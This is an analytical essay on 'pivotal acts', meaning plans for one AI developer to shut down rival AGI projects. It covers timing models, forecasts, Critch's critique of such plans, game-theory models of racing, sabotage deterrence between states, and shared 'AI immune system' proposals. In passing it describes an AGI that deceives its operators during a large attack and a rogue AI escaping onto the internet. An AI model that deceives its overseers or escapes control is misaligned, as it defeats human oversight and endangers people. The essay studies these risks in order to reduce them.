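Outside assessors can narrow the gap only as far as the company lets them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe how far they rested on redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

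A developer's public and private statements can differ subtly. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain, with a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor well below 2.

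Companies have begun to disclose more. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) acknowledges that labs rarely share such data.

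Secrecy can delay the act itself as well as mislead outsiders about its possible date. If the enforcement AI were ready in month 18 but governments first learned of it when the company released it in month 20, and talks then took nine months, the agreed halt would come in month 29.

### The deadline depends on the lead

An AI that could overpower every rival project could presumably also cause a catastrophe. If the leading developer is reckless, the deadline in the example is therefore month 12. If the leading developer is restrained, the deadline moves to the month when the first reckless project catches up. If the next project is reckless, that is month 12 plus the leader's head start over it.

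With a three-month lead, the deadline is month 15, a year before the agreed halt in month 27, so the halt comes too late. With a 24-month lead, the deadline is month 36, and the halt comes in time. The deadline and the halt fall in the same month if the lead is 15 months. The three-month and 24-month leads match the ends of the range that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, although that range was not an estimate of any one project's lead.

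Honesty can shorten the lead needed for the halt to come in time. If early disclosure let the halt begin in month 18, a lead of more than six months would be enough. An outsider who thought leads of 3, 12 and 24 months were equally likely would put the chance of the halt coming in time at one in three if it began in month 27, and two in three if it began in month 18.

The deadline also depends on how far the other developers can be trusted. If the second project is three months behind but as restrained as the first, and the nearest reckless project is 16 months behind, the deadline is month 28. The halt then comes a month earlier, even though the leader's lead over the second project is far shorter than 15 months.

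A careful project that was willing to use force could act in month 12 and meet the deadline however short its lead, which is why short leads make unilateral acts look attractive. But the project would be using an AI it had barely tested. Suppose its AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe during the act in month 12, and each month of testing reduces this by two percentage points. A project that uses its whole lead for testing reduces the risk to 24% with a three-month lead, and to 6% with a 12-month lead.

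The blogger Scott Alexander described this choice in a comment on Critch's post arguing against planning pivotal acts. He thought a project should compare the risk that its AI is unaligned if it acts now with the risk that someone else builds an unaligned AI while it waits. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this comparison. Secrecy is one reason, because a team knows what its own AI can do but has to guess about its rivals' unreleased models. A team afraid of losing may guess that its rivals are very close.

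Alexander gave an argument for thinking that, in the terms used here, a project that reaches its capability date early should expect an early deadline too. A project that discovers it could destroy every competing project has learned that very capable AI is possible now, so it should expect the others to be close behind. It should also conclude that AI can advance quickly and that existing regulation is inadequate, since regulation did not stop the project from getting this far.

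One person replied that a team reasoning well would have reached this conclusion long before it had the AI. They also doubted that such a capability implies rapid progress. An AI might spend a month finding a few bugs in widely used software and turn them into something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. That could be enough to disable the competition without a large increase in intelligence.

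How close other projects are depends on why the first one succeeded. If it used chips and methods that everyone has, its success is good evidence that others will soon follow. The evidence is weaker if it succeeded through a private discovery, or because its unreleased models had been speeding up its research for months.

Recent experience suggests that a leading company's position is not secure. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing thread of short posts, looks at each company's best models on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. This doesn't show how many months ahead either company was, because a company can stay slightly ahead for a long time. But anyone relying on a 15-month lead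 would need a reason to expect the next leader to be much harder to catch.

A restrained leader may also use up part of its lead by waiting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a law that would make a lab wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before the lab uses it this way. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the lab send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each model and then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

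Suppose the careful project needs two rounds of AI-assisted development between month 12 and month 18, and waits 90 days before each. The enforcement AI now arrives in about month 24, and the agreed halt begins in month 33. If the rivals don't wait, the break-even lead rises from 15 months to 21, which is the outcome Bensinger fears. If every lab has to wait, the reckless project is delayed too, and the careful one loses much less ground. So a wait that would set a company far back if it alone promised to wait may set it back only a little if the law requires all its serious rivals to wait too.

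Under the fingerprint proposal, an auditor with a dated fingerprint could later show when a model existed, without publishing anything about how to build it. Patel's rule would reveal more, because anyone could try the model before the company used it to build the next one. But if the model were strong enough to shut down the world's AI projects, releasing it would give that power to people with no restraint, and the deadline could arrive on the day of release. The fingerprint proposal includes an emergency exception that would let the auditor allow a lab to use one named model early to respond to a specific incident. The example given is a harmful model already causing damage, so the exception might not cover a pivotal act meant to prevent the first such incident.

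Planning a pivotal act could itself shorten the lead, by giving rivals a reason to race.

### Can more trust mean an earlier date?

In the example, a project acts 15 months later if it rules out force. If this restraint changed nothing else, more trust in developers would always mean a later use date. In the two invented cases below, more trust means an earlier date.

The simpler case concerns trust in a developer's honesty. Two outsiders expect the leading project to seek an agreed halt. One thinks the project will tell governments nothing until the enforcement AI is ready, and expects the halt in month 27. The other trusts it to warn them truthfully in month 9, and expects the halt in month 18.

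The other case concerns hidden capability. Both outsiders expect only an agreed halt, perhaps because they think armed states would stop anything else. Both began with a 30% chance that the lab already has AI it was not expected to have until month 12. If it does, they expect everything to happen 12 months sooner, which moves the halt from month 27 to month 15. Neither has seen any misuse. The outsider who distrusts the lab now puts the chance of a hidden capability at 8%, and so expects the halt in month 26 on average. The outsider who trusts the lab's restraint still puts the chance at 29%, and expects the halt in about month 23 or 24.

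If both thought that an unrestrained lab could use force successfully, the order would reverse, because the distrustful outsider would expect an attack on rival projects by month 12. So whether more trust means a later estimate depends on whether the trust is in a developer's honesty or its restraint, and on what an untrustworthy developer could do.

A later use date isn't necessarily worse, either. In the example, restraint delays the act by 15 months, but it also delays the deadline by the length of the lead.

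### What the forecasts of 2026 estimate

Most of the following forecasts concern the capability date or something that might help predict it, and none gives a date for a pivotal act.

The closest estimate is in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, where Toby Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An AI that powerful could presumably shut down rival projects if its developers had aligned it. Ord's median year is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years.

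The same essay reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord warns that most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five. Millions of expert-level AIs might be able to carry out a pivotal act, or they might only be able to build an AI that could.

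METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simple model in February 2026 that predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes* (2026). Automated research would probably bring the capability date closer, but the prediction doesn't cover how long the remaining work would take.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

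At least part of this has a less alarming explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its stored-up ideas and use computing power it could not exploit before. On this account, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

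Even if the trend continues, nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to a pivotal act. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The later model was much more capable, so a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

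There is also evidence that popular forecasts are too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Forecasters often describe AI by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and a pivotal act would probably be messier still. However, a company's ordinary research isn't a good guide to what it could do if it put all its computing power into one project.

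A pivotal act is supposed to prevent an AI takeover, so a forecast of takeover would be closer to a deadline than to a capability date. Even if the forecast gave a high risk within three years, people might have less time than that, because the takeover could come in the first year. An agreed halt in month 27 would then be too late.

Turning any of these forecasts into a date of use requires assumptions about which means the project would allow itself and how long governments would take to agree. Adding the 15 months from the example to Ord's median moves it only from 2038 to 2039 or 2040, a small change compared with an interval of 97 years. Those 15 months could still determine whether the act comes in time, because that depends on how far apart the projects are, not on the year the first one succeeds.

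## Does planning a pivotal act make the race more dangerous?

A lab that wanted to shut down its rivals might spend years hiring, planning and raising money before it had an AI able to do it. Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the intention does harm throughout those years, even if the act never happens. He was responding to dozens of people who had told him that the first team to align an AGI should use it to stop every other AGI project by force. When he pressed them, at least a dozen insisted that they meant it, while others said they had only been joking. He wanted the jokes to stop too, because they could badly frighten people who don't realise the speaker is exaggerating.

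He defines force broadly, as any method that violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to, even if nobody gets hurt. A flood of machine-written publicity meant to get competitors shut down by legal means would count.

### Harm before any act

Critch first argues that a lab planning a pivotal act must hire people who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary, or at least tolerate colleagues who do. Such people won't trust other institutions much, and those institutions won't want to work with them. The lab would then find it harder to share safety research, or to win government support if it later decided that it needed consent.

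Distrust would also spread inside the lab. A small team can keep up a feeling of "us against the world", but as it grows, its members know each other less well, and some leave for other companies. Colleagues may suspect that a new employee who questions the plan will betray it. Staff would then have a reason to hide their doubts, including doubts about whether the AI is safe.

If the lab did get a powerful AI, Critch expects its staff to feel pressure to "finally make a difference" with it before competitors could shut the lab down or defend themselves. People who had spent years preparing for one act would find it hard to conclude that their AI wasn't safe enough to perform it.

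Rivals would react too. Departing employees would tell other companies about the plan, and staff there would learn that the lab was willing to invade their property. They might fear being injured if an attack on their hardware went wrong. They would also expect to lose any say over the future, and any chance to try their own ideas about alignment, if the lab won the race. So they would hurry and take more risks. Critch repeated the point two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, writing that a lab intending to burn the world's GPUs "will create a lot of fear".

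Secrecy would not solve this. Being honest about the plan frightens a lab's rivals at once, but hiding it may frighten them more when a former employee talks, because they then know that the lab has been lying to them.

These are all predictions. Critch had no example of a lab with such a plan, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to want one. The campaign against Anthropic in November 2026 offers a little evidence. Its organisers accused the company of trying to amass power for the greater good, although it had announced no plan to shut anybody down. Outsiders can evidently become hostile on suspicion alone, which supports Critch's view of how people react to this motive. It also means that renouncing pivotal acts would not make the hostility disappear.

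### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch accepts most of the case for stopping dangerous projects. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe project does not prevent an unsafe one elsewhere. The argument's supporters warn of what happens if the first group "allows" other projects to continue, but he would say "the world allows", because others can also do something about those projects. The first group could show its early systems to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the other projects.

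He also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly. Measures aimed at hardware would do less damage than explosives or mass manipulation. But he opposes AGI companies planning to build and use these measures themselves. An AGI that carries out a large attack on other people's property might be deceiving its operators in ways they don't understand, and the plan would cause the fear and racing described above.

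One comparison is with banking. Bankers worry somewhat about a regulator that can close a failing bank. They would worry far more if a competing bank had that power, because it would profit from every closure and would judge for itself which banks were failing.

Yudkowsky called the acceptable half of this proposal "a fairytale", obviously impossible in real life. He said that if Critch could get it done, he would be amazed and would change how he spoke about pivotal acts. Critch replied that giving up on mainstream institutions was not productive. Another reader complained that "humanity should do X" isn't a plan, since people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they can't see how to make the United Nations care.

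Appealing to governments and using force are also hard to keep separate in practice. A company might promise to approach governments first and use force only if they failed to respond. It would then have to decide how long to wait, and one commenter expected that this could easily turn back into the original plan to use force. The commenter also noted that a demonstration strong enough to move governments might itself start an arms race. Critch's approach carries some of the risk he warns about, but a company that demonstrates its AI to get rules imposed on everyone, including itself, threatens its rivals less than one preparing to attack them.

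### Compared with what?

John Wentworth accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause problems, but objected that Critch had only listed the drawbacks of one plan. To choose between plans, people need to know how much each reduces the chance of extinction. Wentworth said critics could complete the argument by claiming that a unilateral act would be so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher chance of extinction. Or they could claim that aiming for one would not reduce that chance much more than aiming for a joint act by many governments. He expected most critics to believe the second claim, and thought they were wrong. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying out a pivotal act "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after other people react to the intention.

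Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act as if it could happen without any preparation. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of such an invasive act without first alarming other labs and institutions, so any assessment of the act must include the effects of intending it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab's plan for a pivotal act makes its rivals hurry, which raises the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points whether or not the lab wins the race. If the lab wins and gets the chance to act, the act will lower the risk by 40 points. The plan then does more good than harm only if the lab has better than a one-in-eight chance of getting that far. If five labs make the same plan, all five add to their rivals' fear, but at most one of them will be first.

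Wentworth is right that a list of harms doesn't settle the matter. But he gave no calculation for his estimate, and it covers only the chance that someone carries out a pivotal act. That is higher than the chance that the act goes well.

Wentworth's pessimism about governments came largely from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. Governments had seen frightening results and many proposed rules, yet had not banned the work. Wentworth asked why a demonstration by an AI company would do better, especially since a ban on AI would cost far more money. Steven Byrnes thought this was a good question and wanted a theory that explained both why governments fund such research and why they would respond helpfully to AGI. One answer was that the United States had already begun a costly policy of denying AI training chips to China, but had done nothing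 comparable in biology. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research, though he still did not expect a ban.

Two commenters compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus. One imagined a virus engineered to make people support a ban on gain-of-function research. The other imagined one that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked, this commenter argued, people should obviously release it, because official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. Even a government that accepted this argument would be alarmed to find its proponents running a biology laboratory. Critch expects outsiders to react this way, and they could do so even if the plan were sensible.

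### Is everyone racing already?

Critch's argument matters less if labs would race just as hard without any talk of pivotal acts. One commenter thought the incentives to race were already "over-determined", meaning that profit, prestige and national rivalry would each be enough. The commenter also thought most advocates of pivotal acts would see much less need for one if somebody could stop the existing race.

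AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, warns that companies' hurry to build AI doesn't show that speed is the best move, even for a selfish player. Similarly, people can play chess very hard at an event that isn't a chess tournament, but they are mistaken if they hope to win a tournament that way. Whether the companies are really in a race matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination, on the assumption that nobody else could be persuaded to slow down.

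In another discussion, one participant predicted that open acceptance of pivotal acts would make the race worse, because every project would know it had only one chance, and none would trust the others to align their AI or to stop at the promised act once they had no competition. A second participant thought most developers might cooperate, leaving a race mainly against people who favour speed for its own sake. The first replied that distrust already seemed to drive the race, with each developer thinking "if I don't get to it first, they will", and that the others would make a mess of it.

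### Acting only if the chance arises

Scott Alexander looked for a position between founding a company to perform a pivotal act and ruling one out. He suggested a norm that good people who happen to have an AI capable of a pivotal act should take the opportunity. He doubted that this would speed up the race, because people who want power can carry out such an act regardless of the norm, so it affects only people who care about humanity. Those people should be just as happy if another good team gets there first, so they have no need to race each other.

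The argument works if good teams recognise each other. But a company's leaders usually think they are more careful than their competitors, and may sincerely believe a well-meaning rival is dangerous. Alexander said he had used "good" and "bad" in a very simple way, but thought more moral detail would not change the calculation much. That detail could change it a great deal, because a team that mistakes a good rival for a bad one will race against it and think it is right to do so.

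A norm that people discuss openly also becomes an intention. Once a lab's rivals know that it would carry out a pivotal act if it could, they may not care much whether it sought that ability or gained it by accident. The norm does avoid some of the harm inside the lab, because the lab doesn't have to recruit people for an attack.

Another commenter wanted AGI companies to think about pivotal acts earlier and more seriously than Alexander did. The commenter argued that refusing to consider a strategy because it sounds extreme means giving up on every future in which the first AGI is very powerful. The commenter also pointed out that nuclear deterrence was once an extreme idea, and wanted the major players to discuss the new situation together. Unlike private planning by one company, open discussion could reduce fear if it led to shared rules.

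### A two-player model

In *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, the EA Forum user yefreitor models the argument about racing mathematically, as a game between two equally capable projects. The post includes a warning that software did the algebra and that yefreitor had not checked the results carefully.

Each project chooses whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. If either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and scores −1 for both. Otherwise one project builds a friendly AI, worth u₁ to that project and u₂ to the other, where u₂ is lower than u₁ but better than a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to build it.

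The pivotal act comes in through one further assumption. The winner immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk p only once, even when both projects race. One project's expected scores are then:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | (1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p | (1 − p)u₁ − p |
| **Hold back** | (1 − p)u₂ − p | 0 |

If the rival races, the −p for catastrophe appears in both rows, so the project gains no safety by holding back and gives up its half chance of winning. It therefore does better to race, however dangerous the AI is and however small the gap between u₁ and u₂. This means it is always an equilibrium for both sides to race, since neither would want to change its choice alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to hold back if (1 − p)u₁ is less than p.

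This much of the algebra is correct, but yefreitor is wrong to add that mutual restraint never passes the "trembling-hand" test, which asks whether an equilibrium survives if each player has a tiny chance of choosing by mistake. When (1 − p)u₁ is less than p, a project does strictly worse by racing against a restrained rival, and this remains true if the chance of a mistake is small enough.

With p = 0.6, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, the scores are:

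| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Hold back** | −0.4 | 0 |

Each project does best by copying the other. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will hold back, it expects a payoff of −0.2 from holding back and −0.25 from racing, so it holds back. If it puts that chance below one in three, it races. Two projects that both want to hold back can end up racing because neither trusts the other to do so.

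A project can also trust its rival to be restrained after winning. In the model this raises u₂, the value of losing to that rival, and so lowers the assurance a project needs before it holds back:

| How a project values its rival's victory (u₂) | Hold back if the rival's chance of doing so exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (almost as good as winning) | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| −0.5 (about halfway to a catastrophe) | 60% |

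Alexander's good teams are close to the top row, while Critch's frightened rivals are nearer the bottom because they would not want control to go to a lab that has announced its willingness to attack other companies. A commenter on Critch's post suggested a contract under which every project would agree to stop if the first successful one asked, and the winner would promise to treat the others well. If the projects believed the promise, u₂ would rise for all of them, and the winner would need force only against projects that refused to sign.

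### When trust is not enough

Trust has this effect only if both projects think the danger is high. With p = 0.3 and u₂ = −0.5, racing against a restrained rival scores +0.4, compared with 0 for holding back. Racing is also better if the rival races. Both projects therefore race and score −0.125 each, though each would have scored 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Believing that the rival will hold back doesn't help in this case, because it raises the expected score from racing.

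Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the contest between the United States and China in similar terms in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes his account, quotes his view that a treaty on safety is "fanciful" because falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently. He argued that each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. In yefreitor's model, whether Aschenbrenner is right depends on how likely both governments think a catastrophe is and how badly they expect the winner to treat the loser. Aschenbrenner assumes that governments which took the risk seriously would also see how much they could gain by winning, so evidence of danger alone might not persuade them to stop.

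The model assumes equally matched projects. *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that when one project lags behind another, the laggard does best by pausing under certain conditions. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning and values the leader's victory at 0.5. If it keeps racing, the leader hurries and the risk of catastrophe is 60%. If it pauses, the leader can pause too, which cuts the risk to 40%. The laggard's expected score is −0.38 if it races and −0.1 if it pauses. But if the leader rushed ahead during the pause and the risk stayed at 60%, pausing would score −0.4, slightly worse than racing. And if the laggard thought the leader's victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, at −0.9, it would race even if it expected the leader to pause too. A leader with a reputation for restraint can therefore make the race safer without shutting down any rival.

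### What happens if nobody would shut the others down?

yefreitor also considered a version in which the winner does not take control. If both projects race, the world now runs the risk twice, because the second project carries on after the first succeeds. With p = 0.6, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 84%. With u₂ = 0.5, if the rival races, racing scores −0.72 and holding back still scores −0.4. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does. In the model, a credible plan for a pivotal act therefore removes a reason for restraint, because joining the race no longer adds a second danger.

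The same figures also support an argument for pivotal acts. If both projects will race anyway, a winner that shuts down the other cuts the risk from 84% to 60%. Suppose that planning a pivotal act makes both projects certain to race, and that without the plan they either both race, for reasons outside the model, or both hold back. The plan then increases the danger only if the chance of a race without it is below about 71%. Critch's argument about racing therefore has little force in this example for somebody who thinks the race is already inevitable.

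But the model leaves out his argument about haste, because p stays the same no matter how fast the projects go. If fear of being shut down made the projects careless enough to raise p from 0.6 to 0.84, the plan would lose its whole advantage. The model also leaves out the chance that the act itself fails or starts a war.

### States that threaten sabotage

Governments have more ways than companies to respond to a rival they fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the threat of sabotage between states "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

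AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that rivals have reason to intervene whether a state would keep control of its superintelligence or lose it. A state preparing a pivotal act would therefore be a target even if it sincerely intended to step back afterwards.

Such threats resemble the half of the idea that Critch finds acceptable, in which humanity keeps emergency means of shutting down dangerous AI. But the states that hold those means would also be competing to build the AI, so each would have a reason to call its competitor's project dangerous. A bank regulator is tolerable because it doesn't compete with the banks it oversees, and these states would lack that separation.

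Deterrence can still change the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing against a restrained rival scored +0.4. Suppose instead that the rival discovers the project and stops it in time with probability s, and that a racing state that is stopped scores −0.5. The expected score from racing is then 0.4(1 − s) − 0.5s, which falls below zero once s is above 44%. A threat of sabotage can therefore protect an agreement that trust alone could not, provided the states discover enough of each other's projects.

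AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* challenges this condition. The Cold War powers could build systems to detect missile launches, but a dangerous AI may look much like an ordinary one to anyone outside the data centre, and better algorithms can make an AI more capable without new buildings that satellites could photograph. Even the developers' own governments may not know what the best internal models can do. If a state expects its rivals to discover only 30% of secret projects, racing still scores 0.13 in the example, so the threat fails to deter it.

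False alarms are just as serious. If ten of 100 large AI projects were bids for dominance, a spy agency might correctly flag eight of them but also flag 18 of the 90 harmless projects. A state that attacked every flagged project would hit more than twice as many harmless projects as dangerous ones, and still miss two bids for dominance. The owners of the harmless projects might well retaliate.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker because sabotage has no clear trigger. Under mutual assured destruction, a state promises to retaliate after an attack, so it knows when to act. Sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, when a state can only guess whether its rival has gone too far. If neither government knows what the other will tolerate, one may provoke sabotage by accident or attack a project that its rival considers routine.

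In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended AI deterrence against its critics. As the title suggests, they argue that it is better than the alternatives, a comparative claim like Wentworth's about pivotal acts. If they are right that no superpower would stay passive, threats of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts them as a policy, and governments can only choose how stable to make them. This answers critics who would prefer a world without such threats, but secret projects would still be hard to find.

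Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. In a series, unlike in yefreitor's single choice, each side can learn from what the other did before. A government that has seen its rival keep a small agreement may be more willing to risk a larger one, while discovering a lie can make it less willing. Root also describes the risks of AGI as not yet quantified, which matters because whether yefreitor's two projects can hold back at all depends on the value of p.

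Honest disclosure helps deterrence in some ways but endangers the project that discloses. Suppose a careful project truthfully announces that its AI will be able to shut down every rival in three months, and promises to use it only against dangerous ones. Foreign governments that believe both may wait or negotiate, but those that believe only the announcement know they have three months to attack. A project that expects this reaction has a strong reason to say nothing, however good its intentions, and its silence would give other governments more reason to fear what it was hiding.

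## Could many institutions bring about the same change together?

A project that plans to shut down its rivals frightens other governments whether it announces the plan or hides it. Critch instead proposes spreading the work over many states and companies, so that no single institution ever has the power to change the whole world. He still wants humanity to make a large, deliberate turn towards safety, and objects only to one actor bringing about all of it.

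### The "AI immune system"

Critch's June 2022 essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far harder to break into, and a worldwide network of emitters can send out non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies and states would design and build the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume, without claiming it himself, that such a system would be enough to make humanity safe, so that he can compare ways of getting there.

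He thinks the shared route is safer because it can happen in stages. If the first few countries installed a faulty detector, for instance, others could learn from the damage before copying it. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody has to fear a sudden takeover and no lab has to recruit people willing to attack other companies. He admits coordinating so many institutions would be very hard, and he doesn't predict that they will manage it.

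Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan would include AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

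Yudkowsky is right that emitters in willing countries would not stop a rogue AI in an unwilling one. But he assumes a single world dictatorship, which Critch's plan doesn't obviously need. Each government could run the system on its own territory, as they already do with air defences. Force would then be needed only against states that refused, which is still a serious problem but a smaller one than overpowering everybody.

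Other readers asked whether the detector could work at all. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, suspected that a "pulse emitter" would in practice be a missile with a small warhead. A false alarm would then launch a missile, possibly from the United States at a computer in China. The same reader sketched a design that would be hard to hack:

- Many separate computers inspect internet traffic. Each can send only a short alert in a fixed format to a central supervisor, which has no connection to the wider internet.
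- Each computer also signals 100 times a second that it is still running, so the supervisor notices if an attacker crashes one.
- A person reviews every alert before the system acts.

This design protects the supervisor, but the system could fail without anyone hacking it, because nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI from its traffic. A second reader pointed out that a sensitive detector will shut down harmless computers, while a less sensitive one will miss a careful rogue AI. A precise detector would have to keep up with new kinds of AI, and every software update would give an attacker another way in. These problems would be just as bad if a single company ran the system, so they count against the example more than against sharing the work.

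### Should people still discuss pivotal acts?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but he didn't want people to stop discussing pivotal acts. He expected that something fairly local and act-like would be necessary, even if it was much less extreme than destroying chips. He also worried that when a plan has many steps and participants, it is hard to see which step is supposed to save the world, and so hard to spot the plan's flaws. He argued that if humanity turns out to need a pivotal act, years of open discussion will have prepared people better than treating the subject as shameful.

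His argument works best for people outside the leading developers. An academic can compare possible pivotal acts without alarming anyone, but the same discussion inside a company with a very capable AI may look like preparation and cause the harm that Critch expects from the intention to carry out such an act.

Kulveit doubted that the subject deserved so much attention. He put the chance that planned pivotal acts, as most people on LessWrong imagine them, would be the solution at about 2 to 5%. He called this "one or two bits" more extreme than 10%, where each bit halves the odds. He also thought Bensinger was wrong about which proposals carried a stigma. He said people on LessWrong dismissed the gentler ones as unworkable.

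A disagreement about gradual change underlies the estimate. Kulveit suspects that people start with a strong feeling about whether AI abilities will grow smoothly or jump, then mostly find arguments that support it, though he allows that the arguments may still be correct. He also suggests that people who consider disaster nearly certain are more willing to gamble. Bensinger replies that he doesn't see a pivotal act as a gamble, and compares it to a specific key that fits a specific lock.

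Bensinger also denied having a general belief in sudden change. He said some things develop smoothly and others don't, so each case has to be examined. He expected a jump in AI because humans have no brain machinery specifically for physics or biology, yet the abilities they evolved for modelling their surroundings turned out to work for every science. He thought AGI would have a similar package of abilities and that GPT-3 was not an early version of it.

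Language models descended from GPT-3 have since helped to prove famous theorems, which suggests that the early models had more of the necessary ingredients than Bensinger thought. This somewhat supports Kulveit's view, but the remaining steps may not be gradual, and even smooth progress can be too fast for institutions that take years to agree.

### The virus research comparison

Both sides accepted a ban on gain-of-function research as a test of whether institutions can act in time. Wentworth had asked why governments would restrain AI when they had not banned this research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get the ban first, because it should be "vastly simpler".

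A comment titled *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* considers taking this advice literally. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't. Failure would also do less harm than a failed campaign to regulate AI, which might make the industry hostile, or give one political party a reputation for opposing AI and push the other into defending it. But the commenter vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts thought there were easier ways to make progress in their field.

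Kulveit thought the comparison with COVID-19 was weak because governments care most about threats to themselves. The pandemic was terrible for people, but it left governments relatively stronger. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state directly, so he expected governments to respond. He was much less certain that they would respond helpfully. A frightened government might support inspections, or it might seize an AI company and race to develop AI. He thought outsiders could influence whether the response was helpful.

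Another participant objected to drawing a confident conclusion from any single case. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave other examples in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Governments slowed nuclear power to a crawl, which he regards as a tragic mistake but also as proof that they can hold back a technology. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to alter the genes of human embryos, yet hardly any do, because other scientists would ostracise them and they would lose their funding. AI is a harder case than either, because a company that breaks a taboo on training powerful models could make a fortune.

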